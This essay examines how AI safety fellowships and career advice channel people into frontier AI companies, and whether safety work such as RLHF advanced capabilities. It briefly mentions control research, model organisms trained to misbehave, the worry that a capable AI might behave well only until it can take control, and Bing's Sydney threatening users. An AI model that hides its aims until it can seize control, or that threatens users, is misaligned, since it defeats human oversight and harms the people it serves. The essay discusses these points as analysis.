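Fellowships matter because employers find it hard to judge strangers. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety about whom they wanted to hire. Many technical organisations said they had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they looked for candidates who could work well with little help. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from someone whose standards they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, and one complaint was that every professor says their students are brilliant.

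A fellowship can provide that evidence, because some of the mentors at MATS work for companies that may later hire its fellows. On one of its streams, mentors and fellows pitch projects to each other before MATS matches them, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The projects often lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, and people from the stream often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Fellows can apply for six more months of funding, and MATS accepts about 80 per cent of those who apply, partly on the basis of their mentors' evaluations. A potential colleague may therefore have watched a fellow work for most of a year before she applies for a job.

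MATS runs a fellowship, so it benefits from its conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. It also describes the interviews as impressions, not a quantitative study. But it reported less flattering views from employers, who said three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would sacrifice the research.

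The interviews also revealed a route that fellowships don't serve well. Safety researchers at a frontier company test new ideas, and other staff build the successful ones into its products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. For this second job, MATS found that the companies rely heavily on engineers they already employ, who know their systems. This gives a safety-concerned engineer a reason to take an ordinary engineering job first and hope to transfer. She would do capabilities work while she waited, and might never transfer.

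Anthropic runs its own fellowship, so the company that observes the fellows' work can also hire them. The fellowship began as a pilot, in which Anthropic planned to have 10 to 15 people do safety research for six months. Anthropic says that over 40 per cent of fellows in earlier groups received a full-time offer. In another announcement, it says that over 35 per cent joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. If the two figures cover the same groups, most of those who got an offer accepted it.

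By September 2026 the programme had added separate tracks for machine-learning systems and performance, and for reinforcement learning, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Both subjects can serve safety research, but they are also central to building stronger models. The hiring figures for earlier fellows are therefore weak evidence of what people on these tracks will go on to do.

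### Pay, prestige and friends

Pay is the easiest of the informal attractions to document. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing for a safety engineering job at Google DeepMind, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment*, gave a salary of $174,000 to $252,000 a year. A MATS fellow who took that job would earn more than twice the program's stipend of $6,400 a month, although MATS also covers housing and meals. Nonprofit salaries vary more than people might expect. In 2026, 80,000 Hours offered £112,000 to £130,000 for someone in London to run its database of candidates. Pay is probably a stronger draw for people in academia and small charities than for those at the best-funded nonprofits.

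There is good evidence that advisers promoted the prestige of working at top AI companies, but little evidence of how much this influenced people. Hilton wrote in a 2023 review that these companies had excellent reputations and that working at one would bring "dynamic, impressive connections". In the comments on Raemon's post, one person argued that interviewing the head of OpenAI's Superalignment team on 80,000 Hours' podcast would itself make people want to work at OpenAI. Another thought an interview signalled only that the guest was interesting. Geoffrey Miller wanted effective altruists to stigmatise the whole industry, so that working in AI became embarrassing instead of cool. Nobody in the discussion offered data on whether a podcast appearance or a job listing brings a company more applicants.

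Friends probably matter more than job boards or fellowships. In the 2024 EA Survey, people most often named personal connections when asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, and 80,000 Hours came second, with 34 per cent. The MATS interviews show why connections would also help someone get hired. Together, the survey and interviews suggest that a company that has already hired many safety-concerned people will find it easier to hire more, because each new employee can recommend friends and reassure them about working there. Raemon expected the few people suited to working at OpenAI to know former employees and hardly need a job advertisement. This account is plausible, but it is an inference, since the survey question was about doing good in general. A friend at the company can also put someone off, as several former OpenAI employees have presumably done.

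### How many people would have gone anyway

A commenter called Elizabeth thought that anyone who needed 80,000 Hours to tell them about a job at OpenAI, the most famous AI company in the world, was unlikely to do good safety work there. She thought a listing was more likely to affect someone who already knew about the company and was unsure whether to apply, because the link with 80,000 Hours would make the job look good. Kaufman, who had defended such listings in principle, wasn't convinced that these ones changed anyone's plans for the better. But he also thought they did little harm, since the right candidates already knew about the jobs.

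Elizabeth's argument implies that the OpenAI listings do limited harm as well as limited good. If almost everyone suited to OpenAI would have applied without the board, removing the listings would hardly affect the company. The listings matter mainly for undecided people, who are also the most likely to be misled by the apparent endorsement. By contrast, a listing could easily be the only reason a good candidate applies to a small, little-known nonprofit.

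80,000 Hours publishes more data on its effects than most advisers do, but little of it measures how much its job board brings people into frontier AI companies. It knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through the board in 2024, and thinks its records may miss up to two-thirds of such placements, which would bring the total to about 430. The count covers every kind of employer and includes volunteer projects and grants. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports that a later survey of 91 organisations found about 181 more placements. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, people from the board made up about a fifth of top candidates. These figures show that people used the board, but some of them might have found the same jobs without it, for instance on a company's website.

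80,000 Hours applies a stricter test to its headhunting. It looks for cases in which its search made a difference, such as when an employer hired someone who hadn't applied and whom it wasn't already considering. By mid-2025 it knew of 24 such cases from 491 searches, or about one in 20. It added in 2026 that roughly half the people eventually hired for jobs it headhunted for had never been in its database. The ratio for the job board could be quite different, but the headhunting figures show how much a count can shrink when it includes only changed outcomes. Even these cases show only that the employer hired someone different, who might otherwise have taken a similar job at another company.

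In an older survey by 80,000 Hours, 266 of 2,138 respondents said there was a more than 30 per cent chance that the organisation had caused them to take a new job or graduate course. Taken at face value, their answers imply at least 80 changed decisions, since someone who answers 30 per cent thinks they would probably have made the move anyway. People who like 80,000 Hours were presumably more likely to respond, and the survey covered every career the organisation recommends, most of which have nothing to do with frontier companies.

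A fellowship could affect a person's career more than a job listing does, because it provides months of training and a trusted reference. But people who apply to MATS usually already want to work on AI safety, so the programme may affect where they work more than whether they enter the field. In 2025 MATS asked former fellows how it had helped them, and 123 replied. It warns that the respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and that their answers were subjective. A better test would be to follow applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected and count how many joined a frontier AI company anyway. MATS rejects most applicants, so there should be many narrow rejections to study.

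## Where the people went

Nobody appears to have published a full list of the safety-concerned people who joined frontier AI companies, or of the teams they joined. The nearest substitutes are records of people who completed fellowships, because the organisers keep in touch with them and most have public profiles that name an employer. These records show fairly well who stayed in AI safety, but they are less reliable on who went into capabilities work, and they leave out everyone who joined a company without doing a fellowship.

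### The 2024 survey of MATS fellows

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. About 35 of the 72 (49 per cent) were working on alignment or on control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if its goals are wrong. About 21 (29 per cent) were doing alignment research independently, and one (1.4 per cent) was working on capabilities. Most of the other 15 or so were presumably studying or working on something else. One former fellow, for example, was a postdoctoral researcher in another subject and thought about alignment in their spare time.

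MATS originally gave the capabilities figure as 7 per cent, or five people. It then removed two who had not finished the programme in the period the survey covered. Two of the remaining three had replied in September 2024, after MATS had closed the data it used for the statistics, which left one person, or 1.4 per cent. Including those two would give three out of 74, or 4.1 per cent. MATS argued that this would be misleading because it had also left out several other late replies. That is fair, since adding only the late replies that mention capabilities would inflate the share. Still, the figure is imprecise, because it can move from 1.4 to 7 per cent depending on how four people are treated.

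The survey also can't show how many people went to frontier companies. MATS told a reader that people on the companies' safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control", and that some had also chosen capabilities. The 35 people in the alignment/control group, the largest, therefore include both staff of small nonprofits and employees of the companies. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic and work on "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. This person wanted to do useful alignment research, but also hoped to gain engineering experience at a frontier company, career capital and savings.

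### The half who did not reply

If 72 replies were 46 per cent of the total, there were about 157 former fellows, and about 85 of them did not reply. Based on the survey alone, the true share who worked on capabilities could be anywhere from one in 157 (0.6 per cent), if none of the 85 did, to 86 in 157 (55 per cent), if all of them did.

| Capabilities share among the 85 who did not reply | People in capabilities work, out of 157 | Share of all former fellows |
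|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 1.4%, the same as those who replied | 2 | 1.4% |
| 5% | 5 | 3% |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 6% |
| 20% | 18 | 11% |
| 100% | 86 | 55% |

The lowest figure is almost certainly too low. The two late replies bring the count to three, or 1.9 per cent, though one of the three was working on safety start-ups at an incubator. People who have left safety work also have less reason to answer a safety programme's survey, and some may find the question embarrassing.

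The highest figure is even less believable, because it would be true only if everyone who ignored the survey was doing capabilities work. People ignore surveys for many reasons, such as being busy with safety research. About a fifth of those who replied were in neither safety nor capabilities work, and there is no reason to think that such people were missing from the half who didn't reply. For the overall share to reach even 20 per cent, more than a third of those who didn't reply would have to have been in capabilities jobs. A true figure between 2 and 12 per cent would fit the survey without strange assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

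### What MATS has reported since

MATS has since said that eight of its alumni work in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. In a separate announcement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that 80 per cent of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. If the ratio and the 80 per cent describe the same people, about 10 per cent of alumni do capabilities work.

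That is seven times the share in the 2024 survey, but several things could explain the difference. If about one in six of the people who didn't reply in 2024 had capabilities jobs, the share was already 10 per cent then. Some people may also have changed jobs since, and MATS may have used a broader definition of capabilities work. The newer ratio is probably more accurate. MATS said in 2024 that it was tracing each former fellow's employer separately, mostly from public information, and a count made that way doesn't depend on who answers a survey. MATS also has no obvious motive to exaggerate how many of its alumni work on capabilities.

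The 80 per cent figure excludes everyone who graduated in 2025 or later. That is reasonable, since recent fellows may still be looking for work, but MATS has grown, so the figure omits some of its largest groups. Other programmes also report high shares of alumni in safety. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, reports 90 per cent, and the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy jobs in Europe, reports 70 per cent (58 of 83 people). These percentages don't show what the rest are doing, and a programme that wants applicants and donations has more reason to advertise its successes than to investigate the others.

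The "frontier lab" column in an analysis of a later MATS survey can't be used to estimate how many people joined frontier AI companies, let alone how many do capabilities work there. The table puts 50 to 100 per cent of each of nine groups of former fellows at a "frontier lab", but it also puts 83 to 100 per cent of each group at an AI safety organisation. In the most recent group, 94 per cent fall under one heading and 100 per cent under the other, so nearly everyone is in both. A member of Anthropic's alignment team could reasonably count as both, but it is hard to believe that all 18 people in that group worked for frontier companies. The written summary also gives a much lower range than the table for the share at safety organisations, 50 to 80 per cent or more.

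### Six hundred and forty-seven profiles

The broadest dataset covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. The researcher who compiled it checked their profiles by hand, with some help from AI tools, so the results don't depend on survey responses. He estimated that 4.5 per cent, or about 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

This estimate is the most useful single number on the subject, but it includes everyone at a frontier company who was not explicitly on a safety team, whether or not they worked on capabilities. A policy adviser, a security engineer or a recruiter would all count. Policy staff could be a substantial part of the total, because the second-largest group in the data, 118 people, came from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. But the estimate omits people on safety teams whose work improves the product, and anyone doing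 capabilities work at a smaller company.

Profiles are also a poor guide to what people do. The respondent who was joining Anthropic to study misbehaving models would have the title "Member of Technical Staff". Holden Karnofsky had much the same title when he went there to work on its scaling policy, and an engineer on the pretraining team could have it too. Somebody who lists only the company and that title might be counted among the 30 by mistake, or left out because of a generous guess about their work. The researcher had no formal definition of AI safety work and said he was "eyeballing it a bit". He described his results as directional, which seems right. A careful recount might find 15 people or 50, but is unlikely to find 300.

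The average of 4.5 per cent also hides large differences between programmes. Tarbell trains journalists and Talos prepares people for policy jobs, so few of their fellows could get a job training AI models. Three mainly technical programmes, MATS, Apart Research and PIBBSS, supplied 218, 52 and 31 of the profiles. If all of the roughly 30 people in capabilities work came from these three, their share there would be about 10 per cent, close to the figure implied by the MATS ratio. This is an upper estimate, since some of the 30 presumably came from other programmes. Both sources suggest that most fellows did not end up in capabilities work.

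### Fellows who tried to join frontier companies

MATS followed one group more closely, the 36 people who stayed on from April to July 2024 for four more months of research after the main programme. Most worked in London or remotely, and MATS took the London group to Google DeepMind's offices to meet safety researchers and pitch their projects. Sixteen people described their career plans towards the end, and about five months later 18 answered questions.

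Most of the 18 people had wanted to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Several had applied without success, and at least one person who had aimed for these companies was unemployed. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were pursuing PhDs. Three had no job, which MATS regarded as a partial failure of its support.

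One person joined a frontier company in a technical job outside safety. A single case can't establish a pattern, but it fits the worry that people who can't get one of the few safety jobs may take an ordinary engineering job, which the companies have more of, to gain experience. At least 60 per cent of the scholars were concerned about whether they had enough technical experience, and some mentioned that top companies ask for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. MATS's category for plans to join existing organisations also included technical jobs in capabilities and general engineering, so some of these plans were probably not for safety work.

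One in 18 is 5.6 per cent, similar to the estimate from the 647 profiles. The similarity means little because the sample is so small that the true rate could easily be below 1 per cent or above 25 per cent, even if the people who answered were typical of the whole group.

Five months is also too short a follow-up to show that the group had no route into the companies. Sara Price, one of the scholars quoted in MATS's report on the extension, has since gone to work at Anthropic, and MATS cites her as an example of someone it helped to get hired. And the results of a general fellowship in 2024 are a poor guide to programmes run by the companies themselves, such as Anthropic's, which hires many of its own fellows.

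### People who got advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours reaches far more people than any fellowship, but its data show less about where they went. Its advisers held 5,362 calls between 2020 and 2024, according to the 80,000 Hours review. People who had a call in 2024 rated its usefulness 6.03 out of 7 on average, but someone could find a call very useful whether they then joined a pretraining team or decided against it.

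If 1 per cent of the advice calls had led someone into capabilities work at a frontier company, that would be more than 50 people, compared with about 30 in all non-safety jobs in the fellowship data. The 1 per cent is invented, and some people had more than one call or wanted advice on other problems, such as global health. The example shows only that the fellowships could account for a small share of the people who moved into capabilities work.

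80,000 Hours breaks down the placements it knows of from its job board by organisation. The employer's name is enough to identify safety work at a small alignment nonprofit, but not at OpenAI, which hires for both safety and other roles. The placements also overlap with the fellowship records, because the 80,000 Hours update for late 2025 counted fellowships as placements and mentioned MATS by name. Someone who found MATS on the job board and then joined Anthropic might therefore appear in both sets of data, and adding the totals would count her twice.

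In another review, 80,000 Hours described how it tried to score people's career changes. It said it put little weight on the resulting estimates because it was hard to get accurate information on response rates and on what people would have done otherwise. The score also measures only changes that 80,000 Hours expects to be good for the world, and it was not designed to detect people whom the advice had led into harmful jobs.

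### Known moves into capabilities work, and away from it

The clearest individual cases are the two former fellows in the MATS survey who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also worked on alignment. Neither explained the move. They may have wanted influence or skills, thought a stronger Anthropic was good for safety, or liked the work. It is also unclear whether MATS made the move more likely, since someone able to pretrain frontier models might have joined Anthropic without it.

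Fellowships can also move people away from capabilities work. MATS asked the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done without it, and 21 per cent (about 13 people) named a job at a technology company that had nothing to do with alignment. Some of those jobs might have been in AI, in which case the programme could have taken people out of capabilities work, at least for a few months. Participants could choose more than one answer, and 24 per cent said they might have done alignment research on their own without a mentor.

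One respondent to the 2024 survey said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all, and that they were less than 70 per cent sure this was a change for the better. Someone counting placements would have recorded this as a success. People rarely describe both a programme's effect on their career and their doubts about that effect.

These datasets leave out the most consequential moves, those of people who founded AI companies. One founder of a successful AI company could easily have affected the pace of AI more than all 30 people in the profile data combined. A commenter on *AI Safety Undervalues Founders*, a LessWrong post, argued that the central examples of founders in AI safety are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, followed by Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. The fellowship records don't include the founders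 of the first three because those companies already existed when MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22.

It is much less clear that career advice was responsible for these companies. DeepMind started in 2010, before 80,000 Hours existed, and OpenAI started before Todd's 2016 appeal for people to work on AI. Anthropic is a more plausible case, because its founders came from OpenAI and started the company in 2021, after years of safety-concerned people encouraging each other to work at such companies. But linking the founders to any particular advice would require an account of their motives, which a list of former fellows doesn't include.

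### Who is missing from the records

If the software engineer at the bank read an article, applied directly to a frontier company and got the job, she would be missing from most of these records. People who joined on a friend's recommendation would be missing too. Experienced engineers have the least need for a fellowship and are probably the most useful to a company's capabilities teams. Capabilities work may therefore be less common among fellows than among everyone who followed the advice to join a frontier company, particularly in 2023, when 80,000 Hours was still willing to recommend some capabilities jobs.

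The records also show where people were at only one point in time. Someone who was an independent researcher in 2024 may have run out of grant money and joined a product team in 2026, and someone on a pretraining team may have moved to alignment. In the data on nine fellowships, 11 per cent of people did another fellowship after the one that brought them into the dataset, so for many the first job comes long after the first programme. MATS thinks its most important results usually take 6 to 18 months to appear.

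The field's growth also makes older figures less informative. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone, at least three times the number in the profile data. If 4.5 per cent of them took non-safety jobs at frontier companies, that would be around 100 people. The share could be higher now, because junior researchers compete for a limited number of safety jobs, or lower, because there are more safety organisations to hire them.

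Better information probably exists. Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, has done several detailed evaluations of the programme but has not published them. Most programmes could also look up the current jobs of everyone they trained.

Even a complete and current list of employers and teams would not settle what counts as a "safety team". Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) that most of the field's money and staff now go into building AI systems that can do alignment research, in the hope that they will speed up alignment more than capabilities. A researcher who works on such a system at Anthropic would count as safety staff in every dataset described here. But an AI that can design and run alignment experiments can probably also help design the next model.

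## How staff hired for safety come to advance capabilities

Someone who joins a frontier AI company to make AI safer can end up speeding it up in two ways. She may stop doing safety work, because the company gives her a different job or because she comes to see the risks differently. Or she may keep doing good safety work that makes the company's models stronger or easier to sell. She would probably notice if her job changed, but she could spend years improving the product without realizing it, because she and everyone around her would call it safety work.

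### When the job changes

People who apply for safety work can be moved to other work before they are hired. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies steering safety applicants towards other roles, though it gave no numbers or names. A company may do this without any bad motive, since a good engineer who narrowly misses a place on a small safety team may be well suited to a product team. The engineer can then take that job or not join the company.

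Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours survey told candidates not to assume that they must choose between a pure capabilities job and no job. The expert advised them to ask about the company's safety teams, and expected that in a reasonable fraction of cases they could shift an ordinary job towards safety projects.

Companies also reorganise their teams. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, the members who stayed had to find other roles there. A few years earlier, another OpenAI team had split because its work succeeded. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) describes how the alignment team he led improved a training method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to the company's products, and their effort became a separate team. The researchers didn't have to give up on safety to do this, because they and the customers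 both wanted models to do what people asked.

Promotion can have a similar effect over a longer time. Expert 1 warned about people who stay in a comfortable capabilities job, keep getting promoted and never get around to the central safety problems. Each promotion makes it harder to switch to safety research, where a senior engineer may have to start again as a junior. Expert 1 was most enthusiastic about alignment researchers who spend part of their careers at the companies and part at a safety nonprofit, in a university group or working independently.

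### Pay and shares

Frontier companies pay partly in shares, which can strengthen the incentive to stay that 80,000 Hours warned about. In an invented example, a company promises a researcher shares worth $1.2 million, a quarter of them each year for four years. If she quits after one year, she gives up $900,000, or $2.7 million if the company has tripled in value by then. Leaving therefore costs the most when the company is growing fastest, which is also when someone who fears faster AI has the most reason to leave.

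The shares a safety researcher already owns in her company create a conflict of interest even if she never thinks of leaving. They gain value when the company's models improve and sell well, so a researcher whose job is to argue for delaying a release may lose money if the company agrees.

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement, which forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. The silence of people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they had no complaints.

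High pay can also make leaving easier if the employee saves most of it. Shares play an indirect part in turning safety work into capabilities work, because an employee who can't afford to quit is in a poor position to refuse when the company moves her to another team.

### Value drift

Value drift is a change in someone's goals or beliefs caused by their surroundings and incentives rather than by arguments they would have endorsed beforehand. Expert 4 described how this might happen to someone who goes to OpenAI or DeepMind to learn about machine learning. She makes friends among the researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. Eventually she accepts some reason for thinking the risk is overblown, though she never heard an argument that would have convinced her at the start. She could then move to a product team without feeling that she had compromised.

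80,000 Hours thinks employees are unlikely to reverse their views completely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. That shared concern may also make a smaller shift harder to notice. In a company where everyone talks about catastrophic risk, an employee who thought the next model was too dangerous to build can come to think it needs a few more tests, and still sound worried about AI.

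The survey's evidence for value drift is thin and consists of testimony. Expert 4 said that such a story would not be surprising, but did not report a case. Expert 1 claimed to have seen that people at these companies tend to have, or to develop, the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and social conformity explained much of this. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted for its 2024 rewrite gave similar warnings, also without figures.

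The pattern Expert 1 saw could also arise without anyone changing their mind, because optimists are more likely to apply and pessimists are more likely to resign. If half of a 100-person safety team thinks alignment will be very hard, and 30 of those 50 people leave in protest, the share of pessimists falls from 50 to 29 per cent. Some people may also become more optimistic for good reasons, since they see the models and the unpublished research up close. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to question the same people before they joined and again some years later, including those who had left, and compare them with similar people who turned down an offer.

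Christiano's case is evidence against value drift. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and in his 2023 post he listed views on alignment that he had held since 2015. But this is his own account, and he arrived with more settled opinions than a new graduate would have. Expert 4 advises keeping friends who worry about AI risk and continuing to read new work about it. This takes so little effort that it is worth doing even if value drift is rare.

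### How human feedback trains a model

People in every industry move between teams, own shares in their employer and change their minds. Safety research that can directly improve the product is more specific to AI. The best-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is also the one critics usually cite.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback on OpenAI's GPT-3. A model that has only been pretrained continues a text the way a web page might. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common online. To correct this, the team hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to a range of prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts in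 this stage.

The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 50 per cent for equal scores and about 73 per cent for a one-point lead. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

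In the last stage, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model took the place of human raters, who could not have rated every answer. A penalty kept the language model from moving too far from the version that imitated the contractors, since it might otherwise have learned strange answers that the reward model scored too highly.

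The team called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required working only from a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41). Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made the models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would, and that for OpenAI's customers, more spending on alignment was a better investment than larger models.

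That conclusion explains why a company would want alignment researchers even if it had no interest in safety. The raters judged how well answers served the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers made, so their ratings don't show that the small model had become more intelligent than the large one. On some standard academic tests, RLHF made the models slightly worse until the team found a way to limit the damage. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey similarly said that aligning a language model makes it more useful but barely improves its understanding of the world, and saw that understanding as a main source of the danger. On this view, RLHF sped up AI mainly by making it profitable.

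The gain in safety was limited. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size, because it was better at following instructions.

### Who did the work, and why

InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, and people who worried about advanced AI had led the research behind it from the start. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using artificial feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, convinced him to use feedback from real people. The first experiments trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. An attempt with language models that year looked unpromising.

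Geoffrey Irving joined in mid-2017 and was more confident that language models were the right place to study alignment. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of the infrastructure for training language models this way. It finished its first project in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. When Christiano left to work on theory, Jan Leike replaced him. Ryan Lowe led the effort to put the method into production, and he and Leike headed the InstructGPT project.

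Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they would rate highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't judge everything a very capable system does, and such a system might behave well only until it could take control. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 had a more mundane objection, that human judgements were too expensive to train on. He wanted to overcome this objection so that people would start working on the serious problems.

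### Christiano's defence

By January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many people in AI safety thought this research had been a mistake. Christiano defended it, though he added that better RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment. He argued that researchers can't do much about the hard problems until somebody has put the basic solution into practice and can watch it fail. More ambitious proposals also use the same parts. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and are trained on the judge's decisions.

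He gave several answers to the charge that RLHF had sped up AI. He thought it wasn't yet very important to the companies' income, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more important, it also became more certain that someone else would develop it. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and don't aim to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small. He also argued that holding the method back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making later progress more abrupt.

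In a footnote he added later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about how much he had sped up AI. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who had sped it up the most, though not among the top ten. He put the effect at a few tenths of a per cent of the progress in those years, and thought it had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. They are only his own estimate of the harm he did, but few people in his position have offered any number.

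In the comments, he conceded that most of the more ambitious research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well on models like GPT-3 and became practical only with later ones. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He called this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact. He also thought the best argument that safety-motivated people had done harm was about their role in training large language models at all, including OpenAI's research on scaling, more than about RLHF.

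### The argument over ChatGPT

In the comments on the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and so accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. In his view, that success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon, because the only other company with a comparable system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI.

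Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a chatbot anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out within months anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He added that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would have done this or something equally good regardless. Habryka objected that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety.

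Two models that OpenAI released in 2022 offer a rough comparison. One learned by imitating answers that people rated highly, and the other was trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the second was modestly better. InstructGPT suggests a larger improvement, since raters preferred it about 73 per cent of the time to a version trained only on the contractors' examples. But even the imitation method depended on human ratings of the model's answers, an approach that OpenAI's alignment staff had done much to develop. If the company would have used imitation in the absence of RLHF, those staff still deserve some of the credit or blame.

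A second comparison appeared in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened its users. Habryka cited a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that a company couldn't sell a chatbot made that way. One reply was that Microsoft had trained it badly, because earlier models without RLHF didn't share all its faults. Another commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent terrible ones. If so, tests of average quality understate RLHF's commercial value, because a large company may refuse to release a chatbot that is usually excellent but occasionally abusive. But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the episode is weak evidence.

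Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka thought that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that figure. He estimated that powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment, and because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much more dangerous race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so by his estimate RLHF accounted for at least 4 to 8 weeks.

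These are guesses by two well-informed people with opposite sympathies. Even the higher guess is only a matter of months, and it concerns what was probably the most commercially important thing safety researchers had produced. A typical safety project would have had a far smaller effect. But four to eight weeks is a large effect for a research programme of perhaps a few dozen people, and it is many times what Christiano guessed for himself.

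Another commenter argued to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner, and that one has to compare the sizes of the harm and the benefit. That is right, but if the harm of his work is discounted because others would have done it later, the benefit must be discounted too.

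### Reinforcement learning since then

Reinforcement learning has become far more important to frontier models since that exchange. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method, similar to the one behind OpenAI's o1, that others could copy. DeepSeek rewarded its model for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems, which a computer can check without human raters. Frontier companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and work as agents. Models trained this way can discover strategies that no person demonstrated, so the training adds abilities as well as making existing ones easier to use.

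It is hard to determine how much of this is due to the alignment researchers. They showed early on that reinforcement learning could work on large language models, and built some of the first systems that used it this way. But the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT came from general research on reinforcement learning, and rewarding checkable answers is an obvious idea to anyone who wants a model to be good at mathematics. The alignment team probably made this kind of training happen somewhat sooner, but crediting them with the reasoning models would overstate their role.

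The commercial lesson of RLHF still applies to newer safety work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might progress beyond human level, points out that alignment problems could hold back capabilities, because nobody can make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system for automated research. A safety team that solved such a problem would remove the obstacle. The more a company wants to leave its AI systems working unsupervised, the more it needs people to make them trustworthy, and their success lets the company move faster.

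### What safety benchmarks measure

RLHF is a single case, and it stands out because it was so successful. Benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers run on many models, give a broader view of how far safety and capability go together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the results of dozens of models on a dozen capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the single scale along which the models differed most. For chat models, this scale accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. A model's position on the scale is its capabilities score.

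They then checked whether models with higher capabilities scores also did better on each safety benchmark. They used rank correlation, which is 100 per cent if the two orders are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100 per cent if one reverses the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
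|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people like | 79% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
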